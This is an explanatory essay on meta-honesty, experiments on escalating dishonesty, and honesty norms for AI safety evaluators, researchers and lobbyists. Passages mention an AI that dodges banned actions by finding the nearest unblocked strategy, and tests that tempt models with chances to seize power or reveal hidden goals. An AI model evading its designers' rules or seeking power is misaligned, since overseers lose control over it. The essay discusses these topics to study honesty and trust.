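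Other experiments give mixed results. In *Cognitive load promotes honesty*, Reis, Pfister and Foerster (2022) ran three experiments with 40, 46 and 66 people, who rolled dice in private and believed that higher reports would earn them more. Participants lied, but lying didn't change significantly over time in any of the three. In the first experiment, the average report fell from 3.82 in the first half to 3.70 in the second, where honest reports would average 3.5. The experiments weren't exact replications of the penny experiment, and participants also had to memorise strings of letters, which may have hidden any escalation.

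In *Beyond monetary value* (2024), cheating rose from 27% in the first block to 63% in the last when people earned points, and from 11% to 45% when they earned money. The increase in *Lie to my face* was much smaller, equivalent to about five percentage points over 100 rounds for someone who began by lying half the time.

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as escalation. *Moral Rationalization Contributes More Strongly to Escalation of Unethical Behavior* (2020) reports a two-round experiment in which 85% of participants sent a deceptive message in the first round, and 68% of those participants sent the same message in the second. The paper counts repeating a deception as escalation, but these people had not become more dishonest. Everyone who was honest in the first round was also honest in the second.

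Researchers also disagree about whether people become dishonest gradually or abruptly. Welsh and colleagues (2015), in *The slippery slope*, report four studies in which people became less ethical over a series of gradually increasing indiscretions. But Jacobs, in *We Don’t Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior—We Jump Head First*, describes four experiments that suggest the change is abrupt.

Reeck and Ariely (2025), in *Dishonest behavior can transition to continuous ethical transgressions*, looked for people who end up cheating at every opportunity. Participants judged which side of a box contained more dots, and earned ten times as much for naming one side as for naming the other. By the end, 19 of 36 students in the first experiment always gave the profitable answer, compared with 15 of 78 in the second. At least one of the 15 did so from the first trial, without any gradual increase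 in cheating.

Reeck and Ariely also reanalysed data from 25 participants in the penny experiment. By their measure, 52% ended up cheating continuously when they gained at their partner's expense, and 8% did when cheating cost them money. The 8% suggests that the measure picks up some behaviour that isn't cheating for gain. Ariely also worked on the penny experiment, so this is not an independent check.

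In their experiment with 79 people, 45% ended up cheating continuously when the screen showed a running total of earnings, but only about 10% did when it showed how often they had chosen each side. People may be less likely to slide into constant lying if they keep seeing a record of what they have said.

These experiments suggest that some people lie more with practice when they benefit from it, but the effect is often small and doesn't always appear. Most of the experiments involved small sums and lasted a single session, so they are weak evidence about someone who keeps up one important lie for years.

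### Whether secrets spread in the same way

Suppose the evaluator had told the official, "I can't discuss which tests we ran." She would still have had to keep him away from the compute log and the calendar, and her colleagues would have had to keep quiet too. She would have had to conceal the same connected facts as if she had lied, because the 20 traces could reveal the secret just as easily as the lie.

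But she has said nothing false, so she doesn't need a bug report for debugging that never happened. If the official finds the log, he learns her secret without catching her in a lie, so he has less reason to doubt what she tells him next. Yudkowsky argues that lying is more likely than either honesty or silence to set off a chain of unforeseen problems. He doesn't claim that honesty is always the best policy, and he thinks it is sometimes fine to "shut up".

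Silence can turn into lying when someone gives a false reason for it. The man on the supposed business trip refused to discuss his work, but he blamed a client who didn't exist, and that led to the question about his boss. If the evaluator says she can't discuss the test because lawyers are reviewing it, that reason has to be true.

She may also face requests where she can't simply stay silent about part of her work. Suppose a funder asks her to list every test she ran in March and sign a statement that the list is complete. If she leaves out the self-copying test and signs, she has lied. She could write that the list omits confidential work, but that reveals that she has a secret. If she has promised to conceal the secret's existence too, she may be unable to submit the form without lying or breaking her promise. She would have done better to settle, before agreeing to keep the secret, whether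 she could admit that she had one.

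## What does meta-honesty require of a person?

Nobody can decide in advance what to admit about every secret, and eventually someone will ask a question that a person can neither answer truthfully nor safely refuse to answer. Yudkowsky proposed meta-honesty in 2018 for people who accept that they would lie in a few such cases but want others to be able to rely on what they say otherwise.

### Where silence fails

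In *Meta-Honesty*, Yudkowsky writes that if he were hiding Jews in his attic and Nazis came to the door and asked about them, he would lie. He thinks most extremely honest people would too, without pretending it was anything other than a lie. Refusing to answer wouldn't help, because the Nazis would take that as a reason to search. But someone who would lie to them can't truthfully promise never to say anything literally false, so Yudkowsky finds that rule a shaky foundation for trust.

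His other problem is more ordinary. Suppose that last night he hid a marijuana seller from federal agents, and today a friend casually asks what he was doing. He could say that he can't confirm or deny anything about last night, but that would protect his secret only if he always gave the same reply when he had nothing to hide.

The same reasoning applies to questions about what Yudkowsky had for lunch and whom he phoned. He calls the people he might have been in other circumstances his counterfactual selves. If he refused to answer whenever one of them might have something to hide, he could never answer anything. Refusals work better on a narrow subject, such as which submarines carry nuclear weapons, where listeners understand why the reply is always the same. He thinks an honest person should refuse consistently in those cases and has no need to lie.

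### The rule, and what it does not permit

Meta-honesty requires you to "be at least as honest as an unusually honest person." If somebody asks when you would lie, it also requires you to try to describe those circumstances frankly and accurately, and never to swear by your meta-honesty that you wouldn't lie in a situation where you would.

This relies on a distinction between object-level questions, about what happened, and meta-level questions, about when the speaker would lie about such things. At the dinner, "Did the new model fail any of its tests?" was an object-level question. The guest could instead have asked the researcher, "Would you ever tell me that a model had passed when it had failed?" She could refuse to discuss the new model and still answer, "No. If I couldn't tell you, I'd say so." He would then know how much to rely on her if she ever told him that a model had passed,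 even though he had learned nothing more about the new one.

Meta-honesty includes a duty to be unusually honest, and Yudkowsky tells readers never to discuss the idea without stating that duty first. He denies, in capital letters, that the rule lets people lie as often as they like provided they admit it when asked, and adds that meta-honesty is "not an escape hatch". A salesman who lies to his customers every week and admits it to anyone who asks is open about his lies but isn't meta-honest. Pace (2019), in *[Review] Meta-Honesty*, recalls that he at first misread the proposal as permitting this kind of lying.

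Yudkowsky tries the rule on himself by imagining that someone asks whether he would lie to hide that he had robbed a bank during a temporary schizophrenic breakdown. He has to stop and think, and he points out that the questioner can already learn something about him from his hesitation. He decides that he would first try refusing to answer or saying something technically true, but might in the end conceal the robbery, because he wouldn't want to ruin his work for no reason.

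He qualifies this by saying he would tell the people who needed to know whether he could have such breakdowns, and would give up certain positions of trust. If it happened twice, he would be more likely to stop hiding it. He doesn't imagine he would keep up the lie if people were openly asking about it. He also warns that enough pressure can make people violate their own ethics, and that they can't always predict how much it will take. A plain yes or no would have been less accurate, since he doesn't fully know what he would do.

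People can't describe their lies accurately unless they notice them. Yudkowsky asks anyone practising meta-honesty to notice each false thing they say and check whether they would defend it publicly. *Reflections on 4 years of meta-honesty* (2025) describes one person's attempt to do this rigorously. The writer discovered a habit of inventing excuses for being late and pretending to have heard of things, and had even lied to a partner about whether they had seen a television show. The writer says becoming more honest was probably the biggest benefit of the four years.

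Yudkowsky isn't sure that meta-honesty trains people to be honest as well as the rule against saying anything literally false does. He thinks checking whether every sentence is literally true helps people notice their own half-truths, though *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases Is Less Broadly Useful* replies that this is only one hypothesis. He wonders whether beginners should pick a few friends to whom they never say anything false, but fears a rule kept only with some people might not work, like giving up smoking only on odd-numbered days.

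### How much a hearer can learn

Yudkowsky first called his proposal the "Bayesian code of honesty". In Bayesian reasoning, you judge evidence by how likely it would be under each possible explanation. He thought that if you knew exactly what a person would lie about, nothing they said would ever be evidence in the wrong direction.

Suppose you want to know where a friend was last night. Before asking, you think there is a 90% chance that he was at home, 5% that he was at the cinema, 4% that he was on a secret date and 1% that he was hiding a fugitive. You have discussed meta-honesty with him, so you know that he would lie about the fugitive and nothing else. If he had been on the date, he would refuse to say where he was. He tells you he was at home.

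| Where he was | Your estimate before | What he would say | Your estimate after "At home" |
|---|---|---|---|
| At home | 90% | "At home" | 98.9% |
| At the cinema | 5% | "At the cinema" | 0% |
| On a secret date | 4% | "I can't tell you" | 0% |
| Hiding a fugitive | 1% | "At home" | 1.1% |

His answer rules out the cinema and the date, leaving two possibilities that had a combined chance of 91%. The chance that he was at home is now 90/91, or about 98.9%, and the chance that he was hiding the fugitive is 1/91, or about 1.1%. The odds of home against the fugitive are still 90 to 1, as they were before he spoke, so his answer doesn't help you tell which is true. You have learned only that he wasn't at the cinema or on a date, which is true even if he is lying.

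A friend who would also lie about dates would tell you less. If he said he was at home, there would be a 94.7% chance that he was and a 4.2% chance that he was on a date. If he said he would never lie about a date, but you thought there was a 50% chance that he would, the chances would be about 96.8% for home and 2.2% for the date. The value of his answer therefore depends on whether you believe his account of when he lies. If that account is false, you will misjudge every answer you use it to interpret.

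Meta-honesty helps much less when the exception is likely. Suppose the police have been searching your friend's street all week, and you now think there's a 60% chance he was at home, 6% that he was at the cinema, 4% that he was on the date and 30% that he was hiding the fugitive. If he says "At home", the chance that he was at home rises to 67% and the chance that he was hiding someone rises to 33%. The odds between those two are 2 to 1 before and after, so his answer doesn't help you tell which is true.

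Even in the easier case, a friend who says he was at home while hiding a fugitive is trying to deceive you, and he will probably succeed. Few people calculate probabilities when a friend says he stayed in, and if you never thought of the fugitive, you would become certain of something false. A hearer who did the calculation perfectly would also move mostly towards the false story, raising its probability from 90% to 98.9% and that of the truth only from 1% to 1.1%.

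Yudkowsky concedes that "it's still deception", because even someone who has discussed the code at length won't have every possibility in mind each time. He replies that the arithmetic doesn't excuse the lie, and that the speaker should be willing to defend the lie to a hearer who had never heard of meta-honesty. He thinks the lie about the fugitive passes this test.

### Asking without prying

A meta-level question can be so specific that the answer reveals what happened. Suppose the government official's first question to the evaluator is whether she would lie about having run a self-copying test in March. If she hesitates, when in any other year she would have laughed at the question, he has learned something about the test without asking about it directly.

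Yudkowsky forbids this use of meta-level questions. He also asks people to refuse such questions consistently, including on some random occasions when refusing seems silly. He provides stock replies, such as "That question sounds too object-level" and "I should answer a more abstract version of that." The evaluator might say, "I wouldn't lie to a government about a safety test. There are plenty of tests I'd refuse to discuss, whether or not we had run them." The official would then know how to interpret her later answers but would learn nothing about what happened in March.

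Another method is to cover both possibilities in one reply. If someone asked Yudkowsky whether he would lie about having robbed a bank, he would say that either he did rob one and thinks it is okay to lie about that, or he wouldn't ordinarily rob a bank, so the questioner must have some extraordinary circumstance in mind and should describe it. He also suggests announcing that you will either generate a random number or pretend to. If you do generate one and it comes up zero, you act more evasively than usual even though you have nothing to hide, so the questioner can't be sure what your evasiveness means.

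When none of this is enough, the person can say that they "irrevocably worry" about the question, for instance because the conversation would harm some of their counterfactual selves. This ends the meta-honest exchange. The other person is not supposed to press further, and if they do, the speaker may lie. The evaluator should use the phrase even if she has nothing to hide, as long as someone in her position with a secret would feel pressured. If only people with secrets used the phrase, using it would reveal that they had one.

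Yudkowsky shows the procedure at work in a scene with characters from his Harry Potter fan fiction. Dumbledore, who suspects that Harry took part in a prison break, asks him under the code whether he would lie about having robbed a bank. Harry first wants to know whether Dumbledore really suspects him of this, because he would speak more freely to a potential partner than to an investigator. He then describes in general terms when he would lie. He would lie to his friends to protect a fugitive he believed innocent, but if they asked whether he had stolen candy from the kitchen, he would just refuse to say.

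Dumbledore drops the code and asks outright whether Harry was involved in the prison break. Harry says he has to consistently refuse to confirm or deny it. Dumbledore now has a fair idea of when Harry would lie, but he doesn't know what Harry did.

### Why nobody may lie about when they lie

Yudkowsky allows some lies about what happened, but none about when you would lie. In the same scene, Dumbledore asks whether Harry might misdescribe his own honesty to someone he had come to regard as an enemy. Harry says no, because then his friends couldn't trust the description either, since he might secretly consider them enemies.

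Meta-honesty is stricter about how people answer questions about when they would lie than about lying itself. This seems odd, but Yudkowsky's reason is that people give up much less by being strict at the meta level. A householder with Nazis at the door may have no good alternative to lying. Someone asked when they would lie can nearly always refuse to answer, make the question more abstract or answer with an analogy. If everyone does this routinely, it reveals little.

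Yudkowsky tests the ban on an imaginary Gestapo officer who has read his essay. The officer, who is armed, asks whether Yudkowsky is the sort of person who would lie about having Jews hidden in his attic. Yudkowsky replies that if he were hiding the Führer from assassins, he would lie to the assassins. The officer understands what this implies and sends his men to search the attic. He adds that he would have sent twice as many if Yudkowsky had sworn never to tell such a lie, because an honest Nazi who knew the code would not have answered that way.

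The code doesn't save anyone in the attic, but a direct lie wouldn't have fooled this officer either. The ban would lead to deaths only if an officer knew the code, shot anyone who refused to answer and yet believed a direct lie. Yudkowsky admits that such an officer is possible, but he is willing to accept the loss because he expects that nobody will ever meet one, whereas everyone he talks to benefits from knowing that the ban has no exceptions. An ordinary Gestapo officer would ask who was in the attic, and the code lets the householder lie to him.

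The permission to lie after saying "I irrevocably worry" is consistent with the ban because the questioner has had a clear warning. Yudkowsky doesn't want people to wonder whether he has silently decided that they asked improperly and that he may now deceive them. They can rely on his description of when he would lie until he says the phrase, and after that they know they can't rely on his answers.

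Two people can also check whether their conversation is fair by asking each other whether they have kept to the rules and whether either feels pressured. Yudkowsky thinks honest people should never need to lie or even evade when answering these questions. If someone lies by saying that everything is fine, he may call for severe social sanctions against them.

A practised liar could learn the stock replies and claim to follow the code. Yudkowsky says only that the procedure should be as reliable as the person's claim to be meta-honest, and people have to judge that claim by other means. *Reflections on 4 years of meta-honesty* reports that its author remembers about four occasions when someone clearly took a statement more seriously because of the policy. Otherwise, people who trusted the author with secrets or large sums of money did so for more conventional reasons.

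### Whether people could follow the rule

The literal-truth rule suits Yudkowsky, who is quick with words and whose living doesn't depend on people who expect small lies. Meta-honesty is meant to be closer to ordinary honesty, with more leeway for someone who can't think of a true sentence in time. But answering meta-level questions also takes quick thinking, and the imagined Gestapo officer compliments Yudkowsky on being "fast on your verbal feet".

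The stock replies help, since people can memorise them. Yudkowsky also asks people to email him if they find that the code gave a questioner too much power, so that he can consider changing or abandoning it. The code remains difficult for people whose faces and pauses reveal their thoughts. One reader of the post commented that questioners usually caught him out because he was visibly thinking, and that a subtle policy would only make him think for longer.

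Predicting your own behaviour may be harder than finding the words. *Reflections on 4 years of meta-honesty* points out that it is easy to say you would never lie about something until you have done it. The writer sometimes became distressed about possibly having broken a forgotten assurance, and asked friends what they had heard years before. The writer therefore usually gave noncommittal answers about specific situations, which made the policy less useful. Hardly anyone asked, and most questions were about absurd situations such as secret murders. The writer could remember only one somewhat important occasion when somebody seriously wanted to know.

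Another difficulty is that the rule tells people to match an unusually honest person, and they may disagree about what such a person would do. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *10 Implications of Automatic Norms* that we expect everyone to know at once, without discussion, whether an action breaks a norm. This may have worked in small groups whose members grew up together and gossiped about the same cases. People now learn their norms from very different examples, so they often disagree without realising it and suspect each other of bad motives.

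Surveys suggest that people disagree about lying. In *On Being Honest About Dishonesty*, Huppert, Herzog and colleagues (2023) asked 130 people in Chicago parks which statement about lying they most agreed with. Of these, 45% said lying was sometimes okay, 42% said rarely and 8% said never. Among 166 government officials, 52% chose "never", although only 36% said they never lied.

Yudkowsky treats this disagreement as a reason to talk about honesty, because otherwise people discover their differences only when one accuses the other of lying. He grew up thinking that saying something false was obviously much worse than leaving something out, but later read about experiments in which people on the receiving end often preferred a kind lie to an omission. He still wants to say true things almost all the time, but he no longer assumes that everyone else will see this as a favour.

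However, people may trust you less if you talk openly about when you lie. In one experiment, Huppert and colleagues had 1,021 people read an interview with an invented politician, who said either that it was never okay for a politician to lie or that it sometimes was. Participants then learned that he had lied about where his campaign money came from. They thought he was less of a hypocrite if he had said lying was sometimes okay, but they also thought he was less moral and were less willing to vote for him, mainly, it seems, because they expected him to lie more in future.

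This politician was not meta-honest, since he lied for his own benefit and never explained which lies he thought were acceptable. In later experiments, speakers who said that lying was "rarely" okay lost less trust than those who said "sometimes", and a meta-honest person's answer should sound more like "rarely". But people have a reason to overstate their honesty, and they seem to know it. Of 154 people asked in a laboratory, 10% said their private view was that lying was never okay, but 29% said they would give that answer to gain the public's trust. Yudkowsky recommends meta-honesty only to people who are comfortable "not trying to appear any more honest than they are", which excludes those who would change their answer in this way.

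Yudkowsky also worries that the idea is too subtle, certainly for Twitter and possibly for the rationalists. People might reduce it to a rule that you may lie as long as you would admit it to someone who asked about that exact lie and remembered to invoke the code. Later versions have tended to be simpler. *Elements of Rationalist Discourse* (2023), a list of discussion norms, uses "meta-honesty" to mean making it easy for others to tell how honest you are, and puts it under a broader rule against trying to give people false beliefs.

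He has no real solution to this problem. He published the proposal anyway because he wanted some promise he could keep without exception. If meta-honesty turned out badly, he could declare it a terrible idea and tell everyone to stop, but he wasn't sure this would undo the damage to the ordinary rule against lying.

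## Could meta-honesty work as a norm for people in AI safety?

Two friends who have both read Yudkowsky's essay could start using his code right away. But people in AI safety more often have to convince strangers, such as government officials, journalists and staff at rival companies, most of whom have never heard of meta-honesty.

### What three people might declare

People can explain when they would lie before anyone asks. An evaluator who tests a lab's models under contract could publish something like this:

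"I would never say that a model passed a test it failed, or call a report complete after the lab had made me cut something. I won't tell you which unreleased models we're testing, or whether we're testing any. If I thought a caller was trying to steal a model, I'd lie to him about who could log in to it."

If an official asked her whether she would call a report complete after the lab had cut a finding, she would say no. If he asked whether she was testing anything for Google this month, she would refuse to answer, and she would have to refuse even in months when she wasn't testing anything for Google.

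The researcher at the dinner works for a lab, so her declaration is more awkward. She can promise never to call a release safe if she thinks it isn't, and she can refuse to say whether anyone on her team objected to the last release. But if her manager asked her which colleague had secretly reported the company to a regulator, she might say she had no idea, because refusing to answer would reveal that she knew.

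Admitting this to a journalist would do her little harm, because the journalist isn't trying to unmask an informant. Admitting it to her manager would do more harm, because he would learn not to believe her on that subject. She could decline to tell him when she would lie, but the code wouldn't let her give him a list that left this case out and let him think it was complete.

The third person lobbies legislators for stricter AI laws. If a senator asked whether he would exaggerate the danger to get a bill passed, he would answer that he wouldn't. But he would refuse to say which other senators had privately promised their votes. He might want to add that he makes an exception for bluffing when he bargains, such as by claiming that a draft is the weakest he could accept. He would struggle to defend this exception in public, because he could refuse to discuss his fallback position instead of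 lying about it. He could more easily defend lying to a foreign secret police force about which local researchers had helped him.

Ben Pace (2019), reviewing Yudkowsky's essay, gives his own examples of when he might lie or mislead people. He would probably say whatever a "pathological institution" required before it let him board a plane, and he might lie to free a friend whom a corrupt government had unjustly imprisoned. He might also give a simple, slightly misleading answer if he was exhausted and didn't expect to recover for months. A listener can tell whether the first two cases apply to him, because he knows whether he is a corrupt official, but to judge the third he would need to know how tired Pace is.

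A listener can learn from these declarations which statements he can rely on and which refusals he shouldn't read anything into, but not whether a particular model failed a test. How much this helps depends partly on what he already expects. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026), a paper about honesty in AI systems, bases honesty on trust and argues that the norms of honesty depend on a person's social role. Few people would feel deceived if the lobbyist left out the best objection to his bill, since they expect him to argue for one side, but they would feel deceived if the evaluator left out the worst test result. A listener may not know whether the researcher is talking as a scientist or as an employee, so he has more to learn from her declaration.

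### True statements chosen to mislead

All three people could keep these promises and still mislead everyone they met. Zack Davis, a rationalist blogger, made this criticism in *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases Is Less Broadly Useful* (2019). He thinks people rarely need to lie outright, so a theory of when they may lie doesn't help much against other kinds of deception.

Part of the trouble is that words are ambiguous. Someone who asks himself whether a sentence is literally true could mean "Is it true as my audience will understand it?", which is hard to answer, or "Is it true on some reading?", which is so lenient a test that it hardly restrains anyone.

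Davis compares the literal-truth rule to a patch on a badly designed AI. Suppose a machine built to maximise happiness starts giving people heroin. If its designers forbid heroin, it switches to cocaine, and if they ban a list of drugs, it looks for new ones or pays people to take heroin themselves. AI researchers call this the nearest unblocked strategy. Davis thinks people who have a strong reason to deceive and a rule against lying similarly get good at deceiving without lying, and take pride in their honesty.

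He suggests that promises of secrecy can fail in the same way. In his example, Paris asks Opal not to share the content of their conversation. Opal hates withholding relevant information from people she trusts, so she decides that "content" means the exact words and passes on a paraphrase without Paris's name.

Davis's main example comes from Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged*, in which a government science institute wants to discredit a new alloy. The institute's statement warns that after heavy use "a sudden fissure may appear", and that nobody can entirely rule out an unknown molecular reaction. Davis imagines the young scientist who drafted it. His tests found the alloy better than steel in every respect, but his boss expects a damaging report. He checks each sentence after writing it and finds that it is literally true.

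A reader who knew the institute's motives might conclude that the alloy must be excellent if this was the worst anyone could say about it. Most readers wouldn't, because they trust a scientific institute and have no trustworthy auditor to warn them.

The lobbyist could write in the same style. "Nobody has shown that this model couldn't help a terrorist" is true of nearly every model and of most chemistry textbooks. A lab that hadn't looked for evidence of danger could also truthfully say it had seen none.

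Some readers replied that Davis had criticized the wrong rule, since an unusually honest person wouldn't have written the report on the alloy. This is a fair reading of Yudkowsky's proposal. But it means that the old duty to be unusually honest already rules out such reports, and the new duty to be open about one's lies adds nothing in these cases.

One reviewer thought the new duty could also help, because someone who met the scientist could ask whether he would write misleading things to please his employer, and read the report with his answer in mind. But this wouldn't help the thousands of readers who never meet him. Yudkowsky's rule also doesn't clearly require him to answer, since it covers when he would lie, and he could truthfully say that he never lies in reports. A declaration would be more useful if it also covered misleading people. The evaluator could add, "I wouldn't pick true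 sentences to make a model look safer than I think it is."

A group would find this broader promise hard to enforce. One commenter, a doctor, said the institute's statement sounds a lot like what he tells patients who ask for the newest drug. He tells them it passed a few small trials, but doctors often discover dangerous problems in the first year or two of wider use. He is giving good advice and the institute isn't, but a crowd that punished misleading statements would probably punish him too. He concludes that a moral rule has to stick to clear cases such as lying, even though people should aim higher.

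Davis accepted that the literal-truth rule restrains people most when they want to use information as a weapon, because an enemy who can only select damaging truths does less harm than one who can also lie. He had no better theory of honesty. In a later review of his own post, he stood by it but called it a "defensive" reaction to Yudkowsky's, and said the comparison with AI was very important but not enough to support the whole post.

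### Deep honesty

A more demanding norm is to tell people what you really think. Three anonymous writers argued for it on the forum of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. They use the term "shallow honesty" for avoiding false statements while choosing true ones for their effect. A deeply honest person explains what he believes and lets his listeners decide what to do about it.

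One of their examples concerns AI safety. A shallowly honest advocate tries out different messages and uses whichever makes audiences most worried about AI, whereas a deeply honest one would use whichever best explained why he is worried. In another, a traveller tells an American border official that he is visiting friends, but doesn't mention that he is also going to a conference on AI risk. The writers report that officials more or less took one of them aside for questioning, evidently for mentioning such a conference.

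Their argument is mainly practical. Listeners often know things the speaker doesn't, and can make better use of what he tells them if he hasn't shaped it to get a particular reaction. People also overestimate their skill at this kind of shaping. Capable listeners tend to recognise a sales pitch and have no reason to mention it, so an advocate can put off the people he most wants to convince without finding out.

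The writers also mention the winner's curse. The winner of an auction has often overestimated what he bought, because the person with the most inflated estimate bids the most. Similarly, someone who compares 20 possible messages and picks the one he expects to work best has often overestimated its effect.

Deep honesty doesn't require people to tell everyone everything. The writers accept that some listeners want information to do harm, and that nobody owes it to them. They suggest telling people when you are simplifying, arguing for one side or avoiding a topic. They did this themselves in a footnote, explaining that they had left out their names because signing the post might look like an attempt to win readers' trust. An evaluator with secrets could follow this advice by saying, "There are results I can't discuss, so don't treat this as my whole view of the model."

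This deals with Davis's criticism better than meta-honesty does, because the alloy report plainly fails the test. But the test depends on the speaker's motives, which outsiders can't see and the speaker may misjudge. The writers recommend asking, "Did it feel honest to say that?" A lobbyist who has repeated the same alarming message for a year may well feel honest when he says it. The writers don't recommend deep honesty on every occasion, and some of their readers worried about people who would. One pointed out that a boss who is frank about being attracted to a subordinate isn't being virtuous, and may be harassing her.

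### What changes when a group adopts the code

Pace thinks meta-honesty is a valuable idea and a natural extension of ordinary honesty, but he doesn't think a community can build rules on it yet. He and his friends had to reread Yudkowsky's essay several times before they felt they understood it, and he expects the name to spread faster than the details.

He imagines the argument that could follow. A woman accuses a man of lying and asks whether he is meta-honest. He says he is. She asks whether he would lie in a situation much like the one they are arguing about, and he replies that he doesn't have to tell her. She thought the point of meta-honesty was that he did. He says he may refuse questions that are too close to what actually happened, but he can't define "too close" when she asks. She then accuses him of evading a meta-level question, though neither of them has necessarily broken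 the code.

Pace worries about this confusion because people would use the words to decide who had behaved badly. If someone announced, "I'm not honest, but I'm meta-honest", Pace would expect everyone present to conclude that the group no longer required honesty. His remedy is to let anyone invited to talk under meta-honesty ask to avoid the term and spell out what they mean.

This confusion could be common. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 60% of the people at an AI safety conference have read the essay and half of those understand it. If two people meet at random, there is a 36% chance that both have read it (0.6 × 0.6) but only a 9% chance that both understand it (0.3 × 0.3). In the other 27% of meetings, both recognise the term but at least one misunderstands it, which makes these meetings three times as common as those where both people could use the code properly. Even the pairs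 who understand it would have to find out that they agreed.

Pace later wrote that he hadn't managed to say much very clearly in his review, and that he didn't really stand by its last third, which includes some of this argument. He still thought there was something important to say about rules and what everyone knows that everyone knows. His own misreading of the essay is evidence for the practical worry, regardless of the details of his argument.

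A group can avoid some of the confusion with simpler rules that everyone learns early. One commenter on Davis's post mentioned the Quakers, who tried to be strictly truthful in a sometimes hostile society. The Quaker William Penn wrote that "misleading is halfway to lying, and lying is the whole way to Hell." He also advised people not to pry into secrets, and saw nothing dishonest in keeping them. The commenter observed that a person can comfortably say "I'd rather not say" only among people who think it wise not to press.

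Even people who understand the code can't check whether someone is telling the truth about when they would lie. Suppose an official thinks that 5 in 100 evaluators would lie about a failed test, and all 95 honest ones declare that they wouldn't. If all five liars make the same declaration, he learns nothing from it. If four of them do, the share of liars among those who made it is 4 in 99, or about 4%. If only one does, it is 1 in 96, or about 1%. The declaration is therefore useful to him only if liars are less willing than honest people to make it.

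Meta-honesty might work as a norm, because people who have publicly promised never to tell a certain lie have more to lose if they are caught telling it. But lies about secret tests may never come out. Reputation is also an unreliable guide to honesty. Another commenter pointed out that a third party can ruin an honest person's reputation by falsely claiming to have heard them lie, and that a careful liar can keep a good reputation by lying only to people of low status when nobody is keeping a record.

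The official could ignore the declaration and look at the effects of the evaluator's earlier statements. *On Lies and Liars* proposes to judge people by whether they predictably make others more wrong over time, rather than by whether each statement was technically true. This standard would catch the scientist who wrote about the alloy as well as an outright liar. But applying it takes time and works only if the facts eventually become public.

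Organisations have a further problem, because many people speak for them. When the researcher at the dinner says, "I would never tell you that a model passed when it failed", she is predicting her own behaviour. If she says "we", she is also predicting what the press office, the lawyers and the next chief executive will do. If 20 people speak for her lab, and each independently has a 98% chance of keeping its promise for a year, the chance that all of them keep it is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%.

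A company could still bind itself to some extent. *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, sets out what an imaginary company called MAGMA could promise its own AI models. Only named administrators may make statements under the policy's strictest guarantee, and the company logs each use. A compliance officer reviews the log every quarter and publishes a report. The company encourages staff to expose violations and promises not to retaliate. Forethought adds that a real policy should also state how the company could change it. A lab that wanted the public to rely on a meta-honest declaration would probably need similar arrangements, because few people would put much confidence in "we never lie about test results" without them.

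### Whether safety workers use it

There is little public evidence that people in AI safety have adopted meta-honesty as a group, or that anyone has invoked it in a dispute about a lab, an evaluation or a policy. The person who followed the code for four years found that hardly anyone asked about it. Some safety workers may use it among friends without leaving a public record, but meta-honesty is supposed to reassure strangers, and it can't do that if they never hear about it.

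Some people publicly describe their own rules about honesty. In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, Zvi Mowshowitz sets out a personal code with exceptions, such as allowing himself a falsehood for a good joke if it is harmless and he clears it up within a few minutes. He appreciates others who have similar codes but accepts that many good people tell white lies more freely. Knowing his code helps readers judge his statements a little better. But he writes about AI, and doesn't face the evaluator's choice between honoring a contract and answering a direct question.

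The argument about misleading truths has lasted longer in discussions of AI safety. In 2024, commenters linked to Davis's post under the communications strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation. Commenters linked to it again in January 2026, under the announcement of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book Yudkowsky co-wrote about the danger of AI.

### Honesty towards AI models

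Researchers often deceive AI models to see how they behave, for instance by inventing a scenario in which a model seems to have a chance to seize power. Models sometimes notice, and Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 told safety researchers, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening." A model that has learned about such tests may also dismiss a real offer, such as payment for revealing that its goals differ from its developers'. In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* (2025), Lukas Finnveden proposes that companies never fake deals of this kind. He also proposes that a company choose a string of text, never lie to a model when the string is present, and stop users from typing it. The company would also compensate models that lost out by helping the company, especially if it had deceived them. Finnveden would still allow most invented tests, but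 he objects to an earlier experiment in which researchers offered a model a deal and didn't follow through when it confessed. He praises another in which researchers kept their main promises to Claude.

Forethought's draft builds on these proposals and mentions an alternative, which is never to lie to a model about the company's honesty policy. This amounts to meta-honesty towards AI. Researchers could still invent other scenarios, though they would have to decide whether "I'm a very honest person" counts as a claim about the policy. A model would also have to believe the promise. Potham (2026), in *Making Credible Deals With AI*, points out that a lab controls a model's training data and what it reads, so even the special string could be part of a test. No lab appears to have adopted a policy like Finnveden's. Anthropic comes closest in its constitution for Claude, which describes the character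 and values it wants the model to have. The company writes that it cares about being honest with Claude, is still working out how to balance this against artificial tests, and hopes to help Claude "trust us when it counts", but this hope doesn't yet give Claude a way to tell a real offer from a test. Anthropic has also committed to preserving the weights of models it has deployed, which are the learned numbers that make each one work. Finnveden recommends this so that companies can compensate the models later.

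## When does refusing to confirm or deny protect a secret?

Meta-honesty lets people refuse a question, but a refusal can reveal almost as much as an answer. The evaluator who won't say whether she is testing a model for Google also has to refuse when she isn't, or her refusal will reveal that she is. Intelligence agencies have had this problem for decades, and their solution is usually called the Glomar response, after a ship.

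### The ship and the journalist

A Soviet submarine armed with nuclear missiles sank in the Pacific in March 1968. Soviet searchers couldn't find the wreck, but US intelligence did, and the CIA decided to raise it from about three miles down with a giant claw. As a cover story for the ship that would carry the claw, the billionaire Howard Hughes announced he would mine minerals from the ocean floor. The ship was the *Hughes Glomar Explorer*. "Glomar" was short for Global Marine, the company that built it. In the summer of 1974, the claw lifted the submarine partway before most of it broke off and sank.

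The secret came out after burglars broke into a Hughes office. The CIA's director, William Colby, persuaded several newspapers and the three main television networks to hold the story, but the columnist Jack Anderson broke it on 18 March 1975. Harriet Phillippi, a correspondent for *Rolling Stone*, then used the Freedom of Information Act to request the CIA's records of its attempts to keep the press quiet. The Act requires federal agencies to release records on request unless one of nine exemptions applies.

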